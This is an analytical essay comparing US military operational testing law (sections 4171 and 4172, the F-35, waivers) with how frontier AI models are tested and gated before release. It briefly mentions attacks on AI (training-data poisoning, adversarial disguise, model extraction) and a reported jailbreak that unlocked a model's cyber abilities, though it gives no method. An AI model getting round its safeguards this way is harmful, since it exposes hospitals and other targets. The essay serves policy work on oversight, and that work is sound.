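The independent test set has no photograph in common with the other three. Testers build it from existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defence planning, and include familiar conditions, unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. They also have to judge whether the set is adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the set differs from the training data and how closely it matches the real environment, including combinations of conditions. For example, a set with photographs of snow and photographs taken at dusk would have a gap if it had none of snow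 at dusk.

The programme manager and the testers appoint a trusted agent to keep test material from the developer. The agent helps to build and maintain the test datasets, and works with the service test agency to identify material that the developer has not used in training, which the agency then withholds. The programme manager would like the system to pass, so the arrangement depends on the testers having an equal say in choosing the agent.

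Test data becomes less useful with reuse, even if it is kept secret. If the testers report that the model fails in snow, the contractor can train it on snow. That improves the model, but a better score on the same snowy photographs is then weaker evidence than it would have been the first time. The manual calls for the independent dataset to grow over time, with the growth planned in advance.

### Access, users and later changes

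Testers need to know how a model was made in order to check the developer's own results. Under the manual, they work with the programme manager to write access into the contract. It should cover:

- the training and validation datasets;
- the model's architecture and trained parameters;
- the training methods, including the settings the developer chose;
- the developer's computing environment and its records of versions;
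- documents on safety, on software and hardware assurance and on mission performance;
- software emulations and descriptions of the system's interfaces.

Version records matter because training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models. All this access depends on what the programme manager puts in the contract.

Testers then evaluate the model inside the complete system, with its users. They measure accuracy, response time and how often the system does something nobody asked for. They also test whether users can predict what it will do, notice when it goes wrong and react in time. These measures can change which system looks better. Suppose one model labels 95 per cent of photographs correctly, but its analysts trust it completely and correct none of its errors. Another labels only 90 per cent correctly but shows when it is unsure, so its analysts correct seven errors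 in ten. If they do so without introducing new ones, the second team labels 97 per cent of photographs correctly, compared with 95 per cent for the first.

Live-fire testers add attacks that target AI. They may poison the training data, disguise a tank so that the model misses it, or query the model to extract information.

An AI system can also get worse when nobody has changed it. If an enemy repaints its tanks, new photographs of them no longer resemble the ones the model was trained on. Engineers call this change *data drift*. The manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria, set in advance, for when a fielded system needs another test. Testers must help operators detect drift promptly. They also support alarms, automatic shut-offs and the ability to go back to an earlier version or a safer mode.

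### What the guidebooks add

In 2025, a separate Pentagon office under the official responsible for research and engineering published two nonbinding guidebooks on developmental testing.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and developers revise the models quickly. If a missile hits its target at one kilometre and at three, engineers have good reason to expect it to hit at two. Machine learning has no underlying theory to justify the same inference, according to the department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

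This is a serious problem for testing by sampling conditions, because testers can infer less about the conditions between the ones they tried. To address it, the guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, insisting on testable requirements, and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program has some property. Such proofs are far easier to produce for a small component than for a model with billions of parameters. The guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions.

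The second, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It points out that when there is no operator, responsibility for safety shifts to the designer, the developer and the tester. Its methods include task-based certification and runtime assurance, in which a simpler, better understood program monitors the complicated one and takes over if it leaves safe limits. A developer of AI agents could use both methods, and might, for example, certify an agent to sort a company's email but not to send any. The guidebook excludes business systems and decision aids that don't act physically, so it doesn't cover office chatbots.

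In May 2026 the developmental test office's web page still stated that formally approved policy on testing AI was "not yet available".

The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has come closer to filling the gap. It published frameworks for testing AI in May 2024 (CDAO (2024)) and a toolkit specifically for generative AI that December. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes assessments that help project leaders develop and use the technology responsibly. But project leaders who assess their own projects are not independent testers. The office also ran a red-teaming exercise on chatbots for a specific use, military medicine. Before doctors relied on the software, the exercise exposed biases that could affect patients' care, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported.

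### Chatbots for three million people

On 9 December 2025, exactly a year after the manual took effect, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial frontier models, starting with Google's Gemini. Hegseth told everyone in the department to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. A dispute over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons kept Anthropic's Claude off the site, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). By September the site had more than two million users in a single week, a senior official told Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

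The department's assurance at the launch was about security. In the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), officials said that every tool was certified for sensitive unclassified information at Impact Level 5, a cloud computing standard. They also said that Gemini checked its answers against Google Search to make them reliable, but they gave no test results.

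A former defence official told Nextgov, for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), that the approval process was "arduous". One agency builds a separate computing environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. OpenAI announced the project on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and staff got the product nearly seven months later.

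None of this shows whether the answers are right. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that Level 5 approval covers the environment and the information in it, not a model's accuracy or its fitness for a task. A secure environment doesn't prevent a chatbot from inventing a part number when a supply officer asks it to reconcile two maintenance reports. The department's launch announcement doesn't mention any trial in which ordinary staff did their jobs with the model while independent testers recorded the results. Testers may have run one privately, but the public case for the platform doesn't rely on it.

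The department does have some evidence from real users doing real work. It told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the site to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) reports that such an order traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The saving is too large to dismiss, but the department chose the example, and the figures don't show how good the order was or how fast the same nine people would have been without the model.

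Officials say that they do not intend to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat and that the department develops and tests AI for classified networks separately. Errors are much less dangerous outside combat, though a mistake in a logistics plan can still leave a unit without fuel.

### Thirty days

A month after the launch, the Department of War (2026) adopted a new AI strategy in a memo from Hegseth dated 9 January. In it, Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The memo listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers the department must eliminate. It also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth said in a speech that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's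 *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board cannot waive sections 139 and 4171, so a major weapon that contains AI still needs its operational test before full production. But the independent dataset, the trusted agent and the monitoring plan come from a departmental manual, and the board could waive all of them. The manual requires the test director's approval for exceptions for programmes on the oversight list, and the memo leaves unclear whether the board could override the director. Even fewer safeguards apply to a chatbot subscription, because it is unlikely to count as a major programme unless the director puts it on the list. DOT&E has said that it may keep AI-enabled programmes under oversight until its updated test process is proven.

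The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board, and a unit in the under secretary's office launched GenAI.mil. Congress created the test office to end this kind of conflict of interest.

One reasonable argument for the deadline is that models improve so fast that a unit given last year's model may be worse off than one given a new, imperfectly tested one. The memo goes further and asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without comparing the two. This may be true of a program that drafts travel forms, but it is much harder to accept for another project in the memo, which will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, up to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

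A 30-day limit also allows more testing than it seems to. Writing an independent dataset takes months, but testers who already have one can run it on a new model in a day or two. They could spend the next two weeks watching a few dozen staff use the model. The ChatGPT project took far longer than 30 days, but much of that time went into building an environment that later versions can also use.

The memo calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days. These could become a good operational test if someone independent recorded the failures. Instead, the CDAO is to measure how quickly systems are deployed, how much they are used and how they affect missions, and the department will base funding mainly on the last two. Because the secretary has ordered everyone to use the systems, how much they are used is a poor guide to whether they work.

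It has also become harder to tell who would be held accountable for a failure. The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 and removed most of its officials from its website. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and control.

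### What AI developers and institutes could adopt now

Test material that the developer never sees is the best place to start, because it needs no new law and works on any kind of model. Suppose an AI institute hires specialists to write 1,000 realistic tasks for a coding agent, and each task takes three hours to write and check. At $100 an hour, the set would cost $300,000, and replacing a third of it every year would cost another $100,000 a year. If an agent did nothing dangerous in any of the tasks, and the tasks were independent, the institute could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the agent would do something dangerous in fewer than about 1 in 330 such tasks.

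Keeping the tasks secret may be harder than writing them. A military tester can often run a model on government computers, but an institute that uses a company's ordinary interface sends the company every task. A contract forbidding the company to keep the tasks costs little but relies on trust. Running the model outside the company's computers protects the tasks better but exposes the weights to theft. For most purposes the contract is probably enough, provided the institute also retires tasks after a few uses.

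The institute would also want to know that similar tasks were not in the training data, which for a frontier model includes a large part of the internet. A trusted agent could search the data for matching passages and report only the number of matches to each side. Two agents might cost $500,000 a year, and the company would have to let them see training data it guards closely. A company could do a smaller version alone by having one team write tests that the training team never sees. This would cost less and catch memorised answers, but the company would still be evaluating its own model.

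A trial with users is affordable too. If 60 office workers spent two weeks on their normal tasks, half of them with the model, their time would cost $240,000 at $50 an hour, not including the cost of grading. For a company that releases a new version every two or three months, the two-week delay may be a bigger problem than the expense. The company could keep the delay short by recruiting the workers and agreeing on the measures before the model was ready.

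Plans for monitoring and reversal would require the least new work, since companies already watch their products and can withdraw a bad update. They could add a written list of the results that would lead them to withdraw one, and a fixed set of tests to run every day. They would need spare computing capacity to bring an old version back quickly. Checking for drift also means reading a sample of what users ask, which intrudes on their privacy in a way that reviewing a drone's photographs of tanks does not.

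Developers would resist giving access to training data, parameters and methods more than any other provision. The main drawback is the risk that secrets leak, and an institute without legal powers can only request this access. It could begin by asking for a written account of how the company trained the model and for answers to specific questions about the data.

The Pentagon is better placed to secure access for testers, because it is a large customer and its manual already lists what testers should get. The January strategy used that buying power to order officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, but it contained no similar order on access for testers.

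## What a bad test report can stop

A bad report from the test office does not by itself stop the Pentagon from buying a weapon. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete. Once the secretary and the defence committees of Congress have the director's report on that test, the department may approve full-rate production even if the director found the test inadequate and the weapon neither effective nor suitable.

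The section sets no waiting period, so an official could lawfully approve production the same day Congress receives the report. It also sets no deadline for the director, so a late report can delay approval, but once the report is delivered, an official can approve production even if the findings are damning. The department can also start using a weapon before the full-rate decision, but the director must then report as soon as practicable.

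### How low-rate production can grow

Section 4231 of the U.S. Code defines low-rate production as the minimum needed to supply the operational test, set up a production line and let output rise steadily towards the full rate. The official who approves development at Milestone B sets the quantity and can raise it later. If it exceeds 10 per cent of the planned total, the secretary must give Congress the reasons, but there is no upper limit. For a planned purchase of 2,000 missiles, the official could approve 600 before the test was over, as long as the secretary explained why.

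A factory that built a dozen aircraft and then waited two years for a test report would lose its skilled workers, so some production during testing makes sense. But the same argument can justify another batch every year that the test runs late.

This is roughly what happened with the F-35. Its operational testing ran from 2018 to September 2023, and DOT&E published its report in February 2024. The department's acquisition board met on 7 March, and its chairman, William LaPlante, then approved full-rate production, nearly a decade later than first planned (Rosenberg 2024). Lockheed Martin had already delivered 990 aircraft, according to Aero Mag.

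At the planned peak of 156 a year, 990 aircraft would take more than six years to build. Defense One's *F-35 finally approved for full-rate production, years late* (2024) reported that Lockheed was already building at that rate and called the approval "more of a technicality". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the company had never built 156 in a year, but also quoted Lockheed as saying the milestone does not affect the production rate.

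GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) describes full-rate production as the point when a programme has demonstrated acceptable performance and reliability. By the time the F-35 reached that point, refusing full-rate production could have affected only the aircraft not yet built. If the test had found a fault that cost $1 million per aircraft to repair, fixing the first 100 would have cost $100 million, and fixing all 990 built by then would have cost nearly $1 billion.

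The testers kept some influence over later work. LaPlante's decision required the programme to designate two major subprogrammes, and the bar in section 4171 also applies to designated subprogrammes of major weapons. The acting test director said in the official announcement, carried by Seapower, that the programme was working on the report's findings and recommendations.

### Where the leverage comes from

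Programme managers still have reason to fear a bad report, because it goes to the department and Congress, which control their funding. The department can order fewer weapons, demand repairs before it accepts more, or withhold part of the price, as it later did with $5 million per F-35. Congress can refuse the money altogether. Each service may send Congress its objections or newer data within 45 days of the test office's annual report.

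The budget can affect production more than the milestone decision does. In the month that LaPlante approved full-rate production, the new budget request included 68 F-35s for the US military in 2025, down from the planned 83. That cut, whatever its reason, limited production more than section 4171 had.

This leverage is greatest early on. Once a government has taken delivery of hundreds of aircraft and trained pilots to fly them, the manufacturer knows the government has few alternatives.

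### An AI developer needs no buyer's approval

Lockheed has one customer whose refusal to buy the F-35 would end the programme. An AI company sells to millions of people and businesses, and can stay in business even without the federal government as a customer. In February 2026, during the contract dispute that later kept Claude off GenAI.mil, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, as the R Street Institute recounts. Anthropic still released its next models in June.

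The Pentagon also writes the requirements that a contractor's weapon must meet, whereas an AI developer sets its own thresholds and can revise them between models.

A tank can't leave low-rate production without a test report, so its maker wants the testers to finish. An AI company loses nothing if its model's test is never finished, because it can sell the model without a report.

The Pentagon also has reason to take a bad report seriously because its own soldiers would have to fight in the tank. When an AI model helps criminals break into hospitals, the harm falls on the hospitals, so the model's customers may be quite satisfied with it. Even if every customer read the test report, few might change their minds.

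### Five possible gates

Something other than a purchaser would therefore have to hold back a dangerous model. The table compares five possibilities. The US government turned to the first three in June 2026.

| Possible gate | Who decides | On what evidence | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access before release | The National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify; the developer decides whether to take part | Classified tests of cyber ability | None in the order |
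| Export controls | The Commerce Department | The government's own unpublished assessment | Negotiation or a lawsuit |
| Requested limited release | Officials ask and the developer agrees | A preview of the model | The developer can refuse, at some risk |
| Purchasing conditions | The agency buying the model | Whatever the agency asks for | Contract protests and the courts |
| Licensing | A regulator chosen by Congress | Evaluations required by law | Court review, if the law is well drafted |

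### Voluntary access

Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the government could test a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before the developer releases it even to other trusted partners. But the order sets no consequence for bad test results. It also disclaims any licensing requirement and creates no rights enforceable in court.

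The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Because coverage depends on cyber ability, a model whose main danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

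### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, on a Friday evening, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use either model. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

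Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

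Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic found in its tests that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

The government published no test report that might have settled the matter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether the export bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. S&P Global (2026) reported that there had been no interagency review, because this kind of letter does not require one. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers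 tested both the old safeguards, which had prompted the withdrawal, and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The department let some operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards.

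The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long advised companies that remote use of software is not an export. The letter also used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a likely defence of the letter, that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. The essay finds this defence weak because the rules on releasing software to foreigners in the United States already exempt programs that a skilled person could reverse engineer.

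No court ruled on these arguments. The customer sued on 23 June but dropped the case once the controls ended (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After previewing the model's abilities, government officials asked the company to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and disclosed the partners' participation to the government, but it objected to making this arrangement the long-term default, partly because limited access kept the best tools from people who defend computer networks. The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

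The 13-day preview resembled low-rate production because a few outside users had the product while testing continued. But the government published no criteria for moving to the next stage. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the approval system "opaque, almost vibes-based".

OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the government had forced a rival's models offline two weeks earlier. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which does not favor heavy regulation, reached much the same conclusion in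 June.

### Purchasing conditions

A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to ensure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency could design an operational test for those qualities and refuse to buy a model that failed. The agency would need no new law to do this, and a rejected company could challenge the decision in court, as Anthropic did with the supply-chain label.

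The government's buying power comes closest to the leverage behind weapons tests, but it applies only to what the government itself uses. A developer could sell a well-tested version to the Pentagon and a riskier one to everyone else. The February dispute also shows that the government can use this power against a company for reasons unrelated to test results.

### Licensing and the case against it

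A general licensing system would need a law. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop the administration from imposing one without plausible authority from Congress. Days before the Commerce letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for giving the government power to block a model if third-party assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. A House bill, H.R. 6356, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

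Licensing might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

The political objection is more serious. A company waiting for approval earns nothing from its new model, so officials can demand concessions that have little to do with safety. The James Madison Institute fears that these could include limits on free speech, and compares the power with the Chinese government's veto over AI products. The Pentagon's test director has much less opportunity to bargain this way, because the director has no veto.

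Critics also doubt that a gate would keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. The Cato Institute notes that Anthropic was not the only company offering models with advanced cyber abilities. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that this made the restriction hard to sustain. Meanwhile, defenders lost access to Mythos for at least two weeks.

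If Anthropic's tests are right, this is a strong argument against the June order. It is weaker against a gate for a model well ahead of its rivals, and Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The danger of political bargaining is harder to answer and is a good reason to copy section 4171 instead of giving officials a veto.

Congress could, for example, forbid general release of the most capable models until an independent tester had completed a specified evaluation and sent Congress the report. The company would then decide whether to release the model. It might ignore a damning report, since no buyer could refuse to pay, so Congress could let an agency ask a court to block the release based on the tester's evidence. The law would also need to set a deadline for the tester, perhaps 30 days, so that the tester could not block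 a release by delaying the report. It would also have to cap the number of users in the restricted stage before general release, or that stage could grow as the F-35's low-rate production did.

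## Early fielding and waivers

Soldiers sometimes need equipment before testers have finished evaluating it. If roadside bombs are killing people this month, a jammer that blocks most detonators now is more useful than a thoroughly tested one in three years. American rules allow for this, and a system can reach its users early in four ways: commanders can declare an urgent need, a service can use the middle tier of acquisition, the secretary can sign a waiver, or the department can deploy the system even though no one has funded the test.

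### Urgent needs

The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction has a procedure for equipment that the department can field in less than two years. The programme manager forms a test working group before development begins, then writes a test strategy focused on what officials must know before ordering production and deployment. The test strategy can be part of the acquisition strategy, which the milestone decision authority approves.

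The strategy must include a schedule and a plan for a post-deployment assessment, any live-fire tests still to be done, users' feedback and the manager's plans for correcting faults. Suppose the Army sends a brigade 200 jammers after two weeks of testing on a range. Two weeks may be enough to find out whether they block the common detonators without cutting off the brigade's own radios. The post-deployment assessment can cover what the range could not, such as whether the batteries last through a patrol in the heat or whether soldiers leave the jammers in the truck because they are too heavy.

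The service test agency reports its results to the head of the service, the programme manager and, if the system is on the oversight list, the test office. The results inform a *disposition decision*, in which officials decide, for example, whether to withdraw the system or turn it into a regular programme. This decision is the closest thing the urgent route has to an expiry date, but the testing instruction sets no deadline for it, so its timing depends largely on the schedule the programme manager wrote.

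### The middle tier

Middle-tier programmes need a test strategy and the relevant test plans before they can formally enter the route. For programmes on the oversight list, the test director must approve these documents by the end of the planning phase. Other programmes do not need the director's approval, so the service that wants the system also decides how hard to test it. The law that created the route sets a target of five years, after which a programme moves to another route or into ordinary use. The test strategy must plan for that transition.

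The director oversees few of these programmes. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times (2026), although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of them. The whole list has shrunk since then. The other 95 or so efforts may still be tested, because the service test agencies have to plan and report on tests. But they don't get a second opinion from the director, whose assessment of the M1A2 tank was harsher than the Army's.

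Staff at the test office told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests, though GAO did not report a case in which this had happened. A service would have an incentive to try, because once it had fielded a few dozen prototypes through the middle tier, the units using them would object to losing them by the time the programme moved to the standard route. In its letter to Congress, GAO asked whether the test office needs an explicit duty to oversee middle-tier programmes, which lie outside its formal mandate.

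Congress has added another fast route. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists an alternative test and evaluation pathway for new warfighting capabilities. According to War on the Rocks, section 218 of the act makes such pathways available to certain software and fast-moving programmes but does not guarantee access.

### Waiving a live-fire test

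Section 4171 contains no waiver for the initial operational test of a major weapon. Congress did allow waivers for live-fire tests, because some of those would be unreasonable, such as blowing up a finished warship to see whether it stays afloat.

Under section 4172 of the U.S. Code, the secretary can waive a live-fire test that would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". The secretary must certify this to Congress and attach a report explaining how the department will evaluate the system instead. For a warship, testers might fire at sections of hull and individual pumps, then use simulations and records of combat damage to estimate what would happen to the whole ship.

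The certification is normally due before Milestone B, when full development begins. This is a good rule because the programme doesn't yet have bad test results to hide or a production deadline to meet. Programmes that start at Milestone B or C can certify as soon as practicable afterwards, when the temptation to waive testing may be greater.

The waiver has no expiry date. But if the department later upgrades the system in a way likely to significantly affect its survivability, the upgrade needs its own live-fire test or waiver. In time of war or mobilisation, the president can suspend any part of section 4172.

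The test director can waive smaller requirements, such as the rule that testers must accredit a simulation for its intended use before relying on its results.

### The report on early use

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code requires the director to report to the secretary and Congress if the department decides to put a major programme into operational use, or to release procurement money for it, before the full-rate decision. Congress added this requirement in 2006, two years after the United States began fielding missile interceptors that had not been through an operational test. Since 2008 the secretary has had a similar duty to report on live-fire testing.

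The report comes too late to inform the decision to use the system, but the units that have the system and the committees that fund further purchases can still learn of problems from the report.

Testers often have too little data to judge a system. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E published 28 system evaluation reports, and in 10 of them it could not reach a verdict on at least one of effectiveness, suitability and survivability because the system was in early fielding or early testing. In those cases it commented on the system's progress towards these goals. DOT&E does not separate early fielding from early testing, so some of the ten systems may not have reached soldiers. But it lists a lack of operational testing before early fielding among the reasons it judged tests inadequate or only partly adequate.

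Testers are right to withhold a verdict when they have little data, but commanders who know only that a radio is making progress have to guess how it will perform. If they knew that it fails under jamming, they could plan around that. Busy readers may also mistake the absence of a bad verdict for a good one.

### Tests that nobody funds

The Pentagon's office software and networks show how a test can go undone without anyone waiving it. The department is replacing its email, telephone, video and login systems, mostly through the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of its networks. In fiscal 2025 DISA kept installing a new telephone system and connected the Army, Navy and Air Force to a login hub, which lets staff use one organisation's credentials to enter another's systems. DOT&E found that, apart from one cyber assessment of the office software, nobody ran an operationally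 realistic test on any of these projects that year. DOT&E had too few staff to observe that assessment.

DISA did not fund its test organisation, the Joint Interoperability Test Command, to run operational tests of the login systems that year. It planned to open a second hub on the secret network in fiscal 2026 and did not intend to pay for operational tests of either hub. It had yet to fund operational tests of the new telephone and video systems. The telephone system has a known gap in next-generation 911 dialling, which depends on another project to transmit the caller's location. An operational test could have ordinary office workers make an emergency call from a borrowed desk.

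Section 4171 makes programmes pay for their own required tests, but its bar on full-rate production applies to weapons. An office telephone system is not a weapon and has no low-rate production phase, so its managers can deploy it without a test and without recording why. For the login work, Congress had required a formal acquisition programme, which would ordinarily have had a manager and a test plan. The department's chief information officer and DISA used the law's waiver process to avoid creating the programme.

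The public knows about these missing tests because DOT&E disclosed them in its annual report. DOT&E also recommended, for the second year running, that every funded project have a trained manager, a test plan and money for testing.

The department's health record system shows what can go wrong. Its managers began installing a billing component, RevX, in September 2022. Testers tried it in fiscal 2023, and DOT&E reported in February 2025, by which time every major military medical facility was using it. Front desk staff could register patients but often missed details about their health plans, so other staff had to correct the bills by hand. DOT&E judged RevX ineffective for the full billing process, and unsuitable because it was hard to use and the training was poor. The programme office has since addressed several of the findings. An earlier trial at one hospital might well have caught the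 problem with missing details, since it appeared as soon as staff used RevX for routine work.

The table compares the four ways of fielding early.

| | Urgent need | Middle tier | Live-fire waiver | Unfunded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The milestone decision authority | The service; the test director too for listed programmes | The secretary | Nobody |
| What they must write | A plan for assessment and repairs after deployment | A test strategy and plans before entry | A certification and an alternative plan | Nothing |
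| Who hears of it | The service; the test office if listed; Congress for a major programme | The service; the test office if listed | Congress | Readers of the test office's annual report, if it covers the system |
| When it ends | At the disposition decision | At the move to another route or ordinary use; target of five years | No fixed date; a major upgrade needs its own test or waiver | When somebody pays |

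### Restricted releases of AI models

An AI company fields a model early if it gives the model to outsiders while evaluators are still working or before the safeguards are ready for the public. The best argument for doing this is that some outsiders have something like a declared urgent need. People who defend computer networks want the strongest model before attackers have one as good, and a few weeks' head start may let them repair many weaknesses. OpenAI made this argument in June 2026 when it objected to keeping GPT-5.6 from most defenders.

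A company could easily copy the urgent route's paperwork. Before giving a model to 50 security teams, it could write down what it will measure, how the teams will report problems and when it will decide what to do next. After 30 days it might open the model to more people, keep the group as it is or withdraw the model. Without such a plan, a restricted release tends to lead to a wider one unless something goes badly wrong.

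### Exceptions for a rival's release

Some developers' safety frameworks allow them to lower their requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

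Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the danger. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the American government to regulate.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If criminals can already use one model to break into hospitals, withholding a second model of the same ability protects few patients and may leave the hospitals' own staff with worse tools. But the company makes this judgement while it is losing customers to the rival, and it has to compare its model with one it may know only from the outside. OpenAI's conditions prevent it from becoming the least careful developer, but how far its standards can fall still depends on whichever developer is.

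OpenAI's exception has stricter conditions than a live-fire waiver but weaker oversight. The company must justify the change in public, whereas the secretary answers to Congress, which can hold hearings or cut the budget. Neither exception has an expiry date. If the rival withdrew its model a month later, OpenAI's conditions would not require it to restore its old safeguards.

### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

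In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, under which it had promised to hold back a model if the required safeguards were not ready. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026) reports that the organisers of a statement criticising the company cited this decision.

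A waiver applies to one case, and somebody has to sign it and give a reason. If a company drops the rule instead, it can release a model that would have broken the rule without recording an exception. Anthropic's candour has some merit, since a promise that a company expects to break is worse than none. But Anthropic could have kept the rule and allowed narrow exceptions with an expiry date, which would have let outsiders count how often it used them.

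Nine months later, Anthropic chose to slow down anyway. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more powerful. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay.

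The hold on general release is the most useful of these steps for the public because it ties release to the state of the safeguards. But outsiders can check it only if they know how good the filters have to be. If the hold lasts "until they improve," the people who want to release the model decide when it ends. An evaluator could test a condition such as "until fewer than 1 in 100 independent attack teams succeeds in a month," even if that took hundreds of teams. The hold also applies only to general release, so by itself it would not prevent Anthropic from giving a new model to vetted customers.

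The 14-day wait covers the stage when a company's own researchers start using a model to build its successor, which outside testers rarely see. Two weeks is long enough to run tens of thousands of automated prompts and investigate the failures, but too short for a month-long red-team attack. The wait will be more useful if Anthropic decides beforehand which findings would extend it. Section 4171, by contrast, requires a report before full production but no time to read it. A good rule for internal use would require both a test report and a few days to consider it.

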